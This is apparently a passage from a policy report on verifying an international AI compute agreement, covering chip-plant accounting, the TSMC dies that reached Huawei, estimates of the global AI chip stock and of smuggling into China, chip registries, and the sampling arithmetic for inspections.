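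A chip plant tests each die and records which ones pass, so its operator knows how many good dies it has made, unlike the operator of a plutonium plant, who doesn't know exactly how much plutonium it holds. Inspectors can therefore remove most of their uncertainty by getting the chip plant's own test results. Baker's production-line instruments could copy those results to sealed storage as the testing machines produce them, before anyone can edit them.

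Inspectors can then check the rejects. Every wafer of a given design has the same number of dies, so the plant must account for all 600,000 as chips, stock or scrap. If the true yield is 70 per cent and the plant reports 65, it is claiming 210,000 rejects when only 180,000 dies failed. If it leaves the 30,000 good dies in the reject bins to collect later, one reject in seven works, and inspectors who retest 20 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. If it has already removed them, the bins are 30,000 short unless it adds failed dies from elsewhere, so inspectors should also check that the rejects come from the declared wafers.

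A strict treaty makes this much harder. If only 325 good dies were among the 210,000 rejects, inspectors would have to retest about 1,900 for the same chance of finding one. Retesting that many would still be practical for 10,000 wafers, since the plant has machines that test dies all day. A year's production would require tens of thousands of retests.

Once they have checked the rejects, inspectors should watch the plant destroy them. Designers often switch off the faulty parts of a failed die and sell the rest as a slower product, so an agreement would need to define a reject as a die that nobody can use for AI at all. Inspectors should also see failed packages destroyed, because the memory on them may still work. Patel and colleagues report that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached, after the United States had restricted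 sales of the memory itself. The buyers presumably wanted to remove the memory. A scrap record could have accurately listed those chips as dead, and all of their usable memory would still have reached the buyers.

### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

American export rules have barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips and found a die made by TSMC. According to most accounts, including a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) to the US Commerce Department, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo ordered the dies in 2023 and 2024 as if for its own products and passed them to Huawei. Sophgo denies any connection, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*, and TSMC says it delivered nothing to Huawei after September 2020.

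Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies. The committee values the wafers at about $500 million, but that figure also comes from SemiAnalysis, so it is not independent evidence for the estimate. Even if Huawei received half as many dies, this would be one of the largest known diversions of AI hardware, and it began at the most important factory in the supply chain.

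That October, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese governments about a possible diversion, according to its annual report (Taipei Times, 2025). It stopped supplying Sophgo, and in November the Commerce Department ordered it to stop shipping China chips of 7 nanometres or better that could be used for AI. A US inquiry followed, and Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) compared the possible fine with the $300 million that Seagate paid for sending Huawei over $1.1 billion of hard drives. A $1 billion fine would be proportionately much harsher, at about twice the reported value of the wafers. The committee still called the penalty "potential" in its letter of August 2026, and there has been no public sign of a settlement since.

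TSMC's accounts could have been accurate, since it made the dies, sold them to a customer and presumably recorded the sale. An inspector who compared wafers, yield and shipments would have found no material unaccounted for (MUF), even though millions of dies went to a company that was not supposed to have any. Having one dominant producer makes chips easier to count, but that producer can still be wrong about who its customer is. TSMC reports making 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025.

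Counting only at TSMC's packaging lines would not have helped either, because these dies left TSMC unpackaged. Inspectors also have to follow any bare dies that leave the logic plant. A simple rule would let TSMC release a bare AI die only to a declared packaging plant, which would have to confirm the die's arrival and report what was made from it. Sophgo would then have had to name a packager, and inspectors there could have asked to see the finished Sophgo chips.

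The American response has focused on the customer. Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025, chipmakers and packagers must presume that any logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip unless an exception applies. According to 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, some Chinese companies had used the exceptions to obtain chips without a licence, by getting an independent packaging or testing firm to confirm that the chips were not covered. In June 2026, two senators also warned that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms could order custom AI chips from TSMC, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

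A new rule narrowed these exceptions on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC can no longer clear an affected Chinese design by checking the design's technical characteristics itself. TSMC has told staff to halt the affected orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customer has an American licence. Staff must also look into customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries elsewhere. The check on packaging providers might have been the most useful one in Sophgo's case, because someone had to attach memory to the dies.

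A treaty inspectorate could borrow both the presumption and the questions. The presumption requires the customer to show that a chip is not for AI, which is sensible when customers may lie, but it also catches many products that have nothing to do with AI. 박 cites an industry source who expects Washington to approve chips for consumer phones, but only after delays that could seriously disrupt production. An inspectorate that wanted only to count chips could avoid most of this harm by letting doubtful chips ship and counting them as AI chips until someone showed otherwise. It would also have to ask American customers the same questions as Chinese ones, which the export rules do not require.

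### The memory that left before the deadline

China obtained Samsung's memory without having to deceive the company. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced controls on HBM more advanced than the HBM2E generation, with full compliance due on 31 December. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in the weeks between. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung directly delivered a total of 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks China obtained from all sources. They blame the rush partly on the US government, which had let the market know about the restrictions for months.

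An AI agreement would take much longer to negotiate than an export rule, so buyers would have more time to stock up. A state could later assemble chips from memory stacks and dies it had stored before the accounts began. The memory cross-check would also miss these chips, because the accounts would not include the stored memory. Patel and colleagues describe how Huawei relied on its store of TSMC dies to keep up production in 2024 and 2025.

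The agreement could reduce the problem by requiring plants to hand over their sales records from the several years before it was signed. Memory makers know how many stacks they sold and who first bought them. Inspectors would then know how many stacks to ask about, though the records would not show where those stacks are now.

### What the proposals require, and of whom

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include some way of tracking chip production, three include inspections of chip plants, and only two include both: Harack and colleagues' report and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Tracking without inspections relies on what manufacturers report, and the Sophgo case shows that even an honest manufacturer's reports may not be enough.

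Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is stricter about what happens when tracking fails. Under Article VI, monitoring starts at fabrication, and a plant that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The draft also allows caps on output. Notes to a closely related treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest starting monitoring with memory production, logic fabrication and the steps that follow, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. They treat chipmaking equipment more cautiously than chips, since a state could join the treaty, build up its own chip industry and then leave. A factory can keep making chips for much longer than the few years a chip is useful.

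The notes also discuss banning all new AI chips if monitoring proves impossible. Such a ban would be simpler, because any new AI chip would be a violation and nobody would have to track legal ones. But inspectors would still need to enter the plants to check that they were making only other kinds of chip.

Taiwan would have to admit inspectors to TSMC's logic and packaging plants, and South Korea would have to admit them to SK Hynix's and Samsung's plants. The countries that host Micron's memory plants would have to do the same, and the Netherlands would have to let ASML share its delivery records. TSMC has good commercial reasons to object, since its yields and its customers' unreleased designs are valuable secrets. Inspectors could partly address this objection by working mainly at the gates. If the plant crushes its rejects on site under their supervision, and they check what leaves, they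 can count the good dies without learning what fraction of each wafer failed. They would still have to open some containers of phone chips to check for AI dies.

China would have to open its plants too, because SMIC already makes Ascend dies and a count limited to foreign suppliers would miss them. Yields would be particularly hard to check there. Patel and colleagues describe SMIC's yields on its 7-nanometre processes as poor, but expect them to improve. A false figure is harder to spot when more than half of the dies might plausibly fail and the proportion changes from month to month. Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei owns and operates several plants of its own and uses a growing network of shell companies, so inspectors might have to establish who owns a plant before they could ask to see its accounts.

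## Estimating how many chips already exist and where they are

Monitoring chip plants would not account for the chips sold before monitoring began. Buyers had acquired roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, and an AI chip usually works for several years. An agreement therefore needs an opening inventory, a full statement of what each state holds on the day the agreement takes effect. States would write these statements themselves, and a state that meant to cheat would leave some chips out. Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in North Korea and South Africa in the early 1990s. They were largely able to verify South Africa's inventory but never verified North Korea's.

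### How inspectors checked two nuclear inventories

North Korea gave the IAEA its first inventory in May 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had extracted from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took swabs and waste samples at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium, which reprocessing removes, so the amount of americium shows when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples pointed to at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The traces in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors, so there was probably more that they had not seen.

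These measurements showed the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. To find out, the IAEA asked to examine two sites that looked like waste stores in American satellite photographs. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The best remaining evidence was the fuel in the reactor, because measurements of individual rods could have shown whether the operators had replaced an earlier load. In 1994 the operators took out about 8,000 rods and mixed them up, so inspectors could no longer tell where each one had been. American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but nobody could establish the amount.

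South Africa had built six atomic bombs in secret and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in July 1991. The inventory it submitted that October listed its nuclear material without mentioning the bombs, which President F. W. de Klerk disclosed only in March 1993. Inspectors had to work out whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made. The government had destroyed many of the weapons documents, but operators at the enrichment plant had kept their production records, which inspectors used to calculate how much the plant could have made. The figures for uranium-235 did not balance at first, but after more work on the records, the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

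South Africa's government wanted nuclear inspectors to believe it, so it let them go almost anywhere. North Korea controlled both the records and the sites, and refused to give inspectors full access to either. Chip inspectors would depend less on a state's goodwill, because a few foreign companies hold most of the production records. If China declared too few Nvidia chips, inspectors could compare its declaration with Nvidia's and TSMC's records. The chips that SMIC makes for Huawei would be harder to check, because those records are in China.

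### The ledger at the end of 2025

No inspector has seen those books for this purpose, so the best available inventory comes from outsiders. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the database behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which cover sales from 2022 to the end of 2025:

| Owner | Millions of H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies outside China | 15.7 | 78% |
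| Chinese companies, through official channels | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Others, including unknown owners | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

These figures are H100-equivalents (H100e), although Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's 5 million H100e are about 25 per cent of the world's total, which makes the total about 20 million. It also puts China's share at just over 5 per cent, which fits 1.12 million out of 20.2 million. The number of physical chips can be very different from the number of H100e. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* counts them as 2 million H100e. Inspectors looking for a million missing H100e might be looking for only about 430,000 of Nvidia's B300s.

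In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the ledger's "Other" category, which had inflated that category and the total by about a million H100e. The figure of 20.2 million appears to include the correction, since it agrees with a separate estimate of sales. But the error was large, because a million H100e is enough for three 90-day training runs at once, each using 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit proposed.

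Even the corrected total is uncertain, because Epoch AI calculates most of it by dividing Nvidia's revenue by an estimated price per chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million Blackwells, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its estimates are fairly close, but the difference in Blackwells alone is about a million H100e. Nvidia must know the true number, so inspectors could remove most of this error by reading its sales records.

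The ownership figures are weaker. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, but nobody followed individual chips. Epoch AI starts with analysts' estimates of each big customer's share of Nvidia's revenue, then adjusts them to fit Nvidia's statements and the customers' spending on equipment. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Hopper chips in 2024. Meta had announced that it would buy 340,000, but never confirmed whether it did. The difference of 116,000 chips hardly matters for studying the industry, but it is a third of what a forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need.

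These errors partly cancel if the aim is only to learn who owns most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the total. A chip wrongly assigned to Meta probably belongs to one of the other four, and an agreement could require all five to report what they have. Accounting for the 3.36 million H100e in the "Other" row would take more work.

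Most of those owners are probably not hiding anything. According to Epoch AI, they include dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects that governments have encouraged, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of these cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of active data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100e draw about 10 megawatts, so CoreWeave alone could account for 850,000 H100e, or more if many of its chips are newer and more efficient.

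Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They offer this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The figure is a judgement about how far tracing could go rather than a calculation, and it depends on the owners already in the ledger declaring everything they hold. They might not if, for example, a large cloud company lost track of some chips or its government took some over.

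The stock has also grown considerably since 2025. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate continued through 2026, the stock would reach about 50 million H100e by the end of the year. An inventory would therefore go out of date while states were still negotiating over it, unless they also agreed to start counting new chips immediately.

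### From owners to places

A company may own chips in several countries, so the ledger does not show where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large data centres that it could confirm from public sources.

Customs records give a better picture by country, because packaging is concentrated in Taiwan and buyers elsewhere have to import their chips. From these records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China made itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何 2026) reports that China has a larger share of the world's AI chips by number, 18 per cent, because it relies more on weaker chips. A treaty that counted chips without measuring their speed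 would make China's share of computing power look almost twice as large as it is.

Some chips have been sold but not yet installed. Assuming installation takes three months, Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running at that point. Inspectors who visited every working data centre then would have missed the other 4 million, which were in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished buildings.

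The ledger also leaves out chips that their makers have not sold. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China. Some of these may be H200s that Nvidia still held in stock at the end of 2025. They could appear in the ledger as Chinese if Nvidia has recorded their sale, or not at all if it hasn't. An opening inventory should therefore cover warehouses and ports as well as data centres, and every state should report for the same date, so that nobody counts a shipment twice or misses it.

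### Estimates of smuggling into China

Official figures for sales to China leave out chips that arrived in breach of American export controls. These chips are among the hardest to count because their owners often have false paperwork. The most detailed public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

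Smuggling would help explain why the two estimates of China's share differ. Adding the 660,000 smuggled H100e to the 1.12 million that China acquired officially raises its share of the ledger from 5.5 to about 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent in the customs data. The two sources cover different periods, so they only roughly confirm each other. The smuggled chips do not add to the world total, because Nvidia sold them and they are already counted in the 20.2 million, probably mostly in the "Other" row.

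Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China both from how many were diverted from the legal trade and from how many were then sold in China. Smugglers have to do both, so the two counts should be about the same. For each count, Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for the uncertain quantities.

The diversion model starts from indictments and press investigations. The alleged cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China. It then increases the result to account for undetected smuggling. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

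Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators or journalists have discovered. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25 per cent. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, though one of its notes puts the upper end at 60. As a simplified example, suppose that 130,000 H100e of the alleged total reached China. The true total would then be 520,000 if the detection rate is 25 per cent, 1.3 million if it is 10 per cent, and about 160,000 if it is 80 per cent.

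The 25 per cent figure is based partly on comparisons with other crimes, since nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It thinks these are better guides than the rate for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments through the paperwork. That is plausible for a large cloud company with accounts to seize, but much less plausible for a trader who sells a few dozen chips at a time.

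The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Newspapers found between 70 and 100 distributors in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 for that year and between 20 and 200 for 2025. A typical seller could handle about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI allows for even larger sellers during a few months in 2025, when the United States blocked sales of the H20 (a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China). It also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and increases its total to cover the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

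Epoch AI then averaged the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. This narrowed the range, as averaging usually does when two estimates have different errors. But the two models share some evidence, including five cases, and both rely heavily on press reports. A cautious inspector should therefore take the resale model's upper limit of 2.3 million as seriously as the combined limit of 1.6 million.

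### Three estimates and the customs records

Two other groups have made estimates that overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025 in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Epoch AI converted all three to the same unit, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets:

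| Estimate, in H100e | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The two estimates are closer in number of chips than in H100e. ChinaTalk estimates 378,000 chips over the two years, and Epoch AI estimates 466,000. Epoch AI's H100e figure is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried newer models, with Nvidia's Blackwells making up about half of the chips in 2025. The two units are easy to confuse. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, which could be Epoch AI's 466,000 chips or ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e.

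Agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese sellers in 2024 largely from CNAS. If CNAS was wrong about the sellers, Epoch AI's resale model is probably wrong in the same direction.

CNAS researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Some sellers' claims about their stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have advertised the same chips, and some may have exaggerated their stock to attract large orders.

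Customs records provide independent evidence, but the totals vary widely with how the records are read. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, searched for records that named restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 a chip, that is some 540 chips, or about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It considers its figures almost certainly too low, because it could count only chips named in the documents, and few smugglers would name them.

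Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the largest American smuggling case, the $3.2 billion gap would have bought about 180,000 H100e. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so smuggling may not explain the whole gap. But smugglers have more reason to misreport goods leaving Malaysia than goods arriving in China, where selling these chips is legal, so Chinese import records could be among the most useful documents for an opening inventory if Beijing agreed to share them.

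### Whether the largest cases overlap

Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's list. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI counts as 141,000 H100e. In the other, according to press reports, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so are equivalent to about 111,000 H100e.

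Epoch AI treated these as separate because Megaspeed did not appear to be the unnamed company that bought the Supermicro servers, and reportedly had other suppliers. But American prosecutors unsealed a new indictment on 8 December 2026 that links the two. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), a third man conspired with two of the defendants in the Supermicro case, and some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.

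That does not prove that Megaspeed is the unnamed buyer or show how many chips the two cases share. The list's total would stay at 282,000 H100e if none overlap, and fall to 171,000 if all of Megaspeed's missing chips were in Supermicro servers that Epoch AI had already counted. The final estimate would fall by a smaller proportion, because Epoch AI had already discounted the Megaspeed allegation heavily and the resale model does not depend on it. The new charges might also cover shipments that are not on the list, which would raise the estimate.

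Inspectors with serial numbers could tell whether two reports describe the same servers by comparing the lists of chips. Outsiders have only dollar values and approximate totals, so they cannot tell. Epoch AI has this problem with the more than $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China in mid-2025, some of which may have come from the Supermicro scheme. It avoids counting those chips twice by averaging the estimates from its two models instead of adding them.

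### How many violations the missing chips could support

At about 325,000 H100s for a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP and 325 for one of 10²⁴, the uncertain parts of the stock would be enough for the following numbers of runs:

| Part of the stock | H100e | Runs of 10²⁷ FLOP | Runs of 10²⁵ FLOP | Runs of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled to China, low estimate | 290,000 | 0.9 | 89 | 890 |
| Smuggled to China, median | 660,000 | 2 | 200 | 2,000 |
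| Smuggled to China, high estimate | 1.6 million | 5 | 490 | 4,900 |
| Unaccounted for, per Koopmanschap and Barten | 1 million | 3 | 310 | 3,100 |
| All "Other" owners | 3.36 million | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Better estimates of smuggling could matter considerably for a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. If the low estimate is right, all the smuggled chips together would fall slightly short of what one 90-day run of that size needs. If the median estimate is right, a cheat would need to control half of the smuggled chips, although many of them went to buyers who ordered a few hundred at a time. For a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, it hardly matters which estimate is right, because Epoch AI's list attributes 4,800 chips to a single alleged smuggler, enough for more than a dozen 90-day runs of that size.

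China could include smuggled chips in its opening inventory, since Chinese companies can own them legally in China even though smuggling them broke American law. Their owners would be more willing to come forward if the United States promised not to punish them or cut off their suppliers. South Africa gave a full account of its nuclear weapons well after its first declaration, and inspectors were able to use it. An agreement on chips could similarly allow a period for late corrections without penalty. Inspectors could then compare the number of smuggled chips declared with the estimates, and would have more reason to worry if China declared 50,000 than if it declared 600,000.

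### What happens as chips wear out

Chips eventually stop working, so the unknown stock will shrink if no new ones go uncounted. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of Nvidia's AI chips at three to six years. If a fifth of the remaining chips fail or go out of use each year (an average life of five years), the 660,000 smuggled H100e would fall to about 340,000 after three years. Soon afterwards there would be too few for a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP. It would take about 34 years to get below the 325 needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

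Even the shorter wait may be too optimistic. Companies often retire chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, but the owner of a secret cluster could not easily replace them. The owner would keep old chips running, take parts from broken servers, and perhaps store some chips as spares.

Better algorithms also make the inspectors' job harder. If they halve the computation needed to train a given model each year, the 340,000 H100e still working after three years could train eight models that would each take 325,000 H100s today, whereas all 660,000 could train only two at the start. A limit fixed in FLOP would still become easier to enforce as the old chips wore out, but enforcement would get harder if the limit were lowered as dangerous abilities came to need less computation.

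Owners could also hide working chips by claiming to have scrapped them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract scrapped chips from its totals, because recent sales are so much larger than earlier ones. That is reasonable for estimating the world's computing power. If sales have grown at least 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up no more than about 6 per cent of everything ever sold. But 6 per cent of 50 million H100e is 3 million, and an owner could claim to have scrapped any of them before the agreement began, when no inspectors were watching. Inspectors could ask for recyclers' receipts and the accounts in which companies wrote the chips off. It would be safer to assume that chips with neither still work, until they are too old to matter.

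## Following chips to data centres and checking them by sample

An opening inventory soon goes out of date because owners sell chips, move them between buildings, send them for repair and scrap them. Inspectors therefore need a registry that tracks each chip, and a way to test whether the registry is right. They can't check all 20 million chips, but a fairly small random sample is likely to reveal a large diversion.

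### What a registry would record

Ansari compares a chip registry to the accounting of nuclear materials and thinks engineers could build one soon, without any fundamental research. It could follow a chip through five steps:

1. The packaging plant records each finished chip's serial number, type and speed before the chip leaves. The entries have to match the plant's accounts of dies, memory and scrap.
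2. At each sale, the seller reports the dispatch and the buyer reports the arrival. Inspectors investigate any chip that only one of them has reported.
3. The data centre reports where it has installed the chip, and an inspector or a remote check confirms this.
4. The owner reports every later move, including trips to a repair shop.
5. When a chip fails, the owner keeps it until inspectors can watch its destruction. Only then do they close its entry.

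Sales are the hardest step to follow. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell, and others from many small, scattered resellers. These sales already produce export filings, air waybills, carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts, which an auditor could use to trace a random sample of chips. But Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of such tracing as low, because people can forge documents and foreign resellers may not let auditors see their records.

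American law also holds Nvidia responsible for chips that a reseller diverts only if Nvidia knew the reseller meant to divert them. A treaty could be stricter and hold each registered owner responsible for a chip until the next owner confirms its arrival. A reseller that lost 500 chips would then have to account for them, even if nobody could prove the loss was deliberate.

The United States doesn't have such a registry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces its export controls, has licence applications and export filings, but these record past shipments and don't show what is at a site now. Most foreign owners don't have to keep inventory logs for BIS. The exceptions are data centres in its Validated End User programme, which must keep logs and report twice a year.

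Al Ramiah and colleagues have proposed keeping a registry on a blockchain, according to Ansari. That would make it hard to alter an entry unnoticed, but it wouldn't stop an owner from making a false one.

### Recognising a chip

An inspector who asks to see a particular chip needs to confirm that the owner has presented the right one. The simplest way is to check the serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip and inspectors can read by eye or with software. A sticker on the outside of a server is much weaker evidence, since smugglers have put false ones on dummy servers. Inspectors should therefore check that the equipment works in addition to reading its label.

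A cryptographic key is harder to copy, and Nvidia fuses one into each H100 during manufacture. An inspector can remotely send the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign a reply that nobody without the key could produce.

Seals and cameras show whether anyone has disturbed a chip since the last visit. A seal across a rack breaks if someone pulls out a server, but an inspector has to come back to see the break. Technicians at a busy data centre often open racks to replace failed parts, so seals would be more useful on chips in storage or in a building that has shut down. Cameras suit working data centres better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors count the chips and then install cameras to make sure that none leave, which they could start doing immediately if states let them in.

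### How many chips to check

Suppose that a share *f* of the registered chips is missing. A chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* chips picked at random are all present with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. So

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one missing chip. If 0.1 per cent are missing, it takes about 3,000 checks to have the same chance. The number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the missing share.

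The table applies this to the chip numbers used earlier for 90-day training runs. It again treats the world's stock as 20.2 million H100s.

| Size of banned run | Missing H100s | Share of stock | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | 1.6% | 185 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 0.016% | 18,600 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | 0.0016% | 186,000 |

One inspector could do all the checks in a few months under the most permissive ban, but the strictest would require a thousand times as many checks. If a state held a tenth of the world's chips, inspectors would need only about a tenth as many checks to detect the same number of missing chips, because those chips would be a larger share of the state's stock.

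These figures are for one round of checks, and later rounds increase the chance of detection. If 1 per cent of chips were missing, 100 checks a month would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a missing chip within one month and a 95 per cent chance within three. But a 90-day training run would be finished by then, so inspectors who want to stop it need to do more of their checking early.

The formula is a simplified version of one in Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model). Shavit wanted to catch chips that had taken part in a banned run, even if they had never left their registered building. In his design, software built into each chip would save a record of the model in its memory at random times, and inspectors would read these records later. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

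*s* = [log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*(1 − e^(−*rM*)))] × *M* ÷ *T*

Here *p* is the detection probability that inspectors want, *q* is the share of chips that the banned run uses, *r* is the average number of records each chip saves per day, *M* is the length of the monitoring period in days, and *T* is the length of the run. Shavit assumed one record every ten days and a 30-day period, so a chip in the run has about a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one. If that chance were 100 per cent and the run lasted exactly one period, the formula would reduce to the simpler one.

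A cheat might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit found that this hardly helps, because inspectors then have more periods in which to sample each chip. However, a record from early in a run doesn't show a violation, because the run may not yet have passed the limit. His guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit, although inspectors could compensate by setting a lower target.

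Shavit used this to estimate the staff needed to catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90 per cent chance of detection within 30 days of the run's end. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The 232,000 is much higher than the 18,600 in the table mainly because Shavit allowed for a run that lasts a year at the chips' full rated speed. Such a run would need only about 106 of these faster chips, so inspectors would have to check more chips to find one of them.

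He assumed a stock equivalent to 30 million H100s, but the real stock could reach the equivalent of about 50 million by the end of 2026. The same method would then require about 390 inspectors, or 3,900 if the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP. An international agency could probably afford 390, but 3,900 would be many times the number of inspectors at the IAEA.

### Conditions for a reliable sample

Inspectors have to draw chips at random from the whole list, even though this requires more travel. Suppose a state has a million chips spread evenly over 100 data centres and has secretly emptied one of them. Drawing 300 chips from the full list would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing this, but inspectors would have to visit about 95 buildings. If they reduced travel by checking 30 chips in each of ten buildings, they would have only a 10 per cent chance of visiting the empty one.

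Inspectors could avoid the travel by having the chips brought to them. Shavit suggests moving sampled chips to a neutral site, after their owner has removed any storage drives with sensitive data. Some owners might prefer this to having inspectors in their data centres. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar method for enforcing export controls, in which owners have to return a chip at short notice. They rate the method as highly effective, though nobody uses it for this purpose yet.

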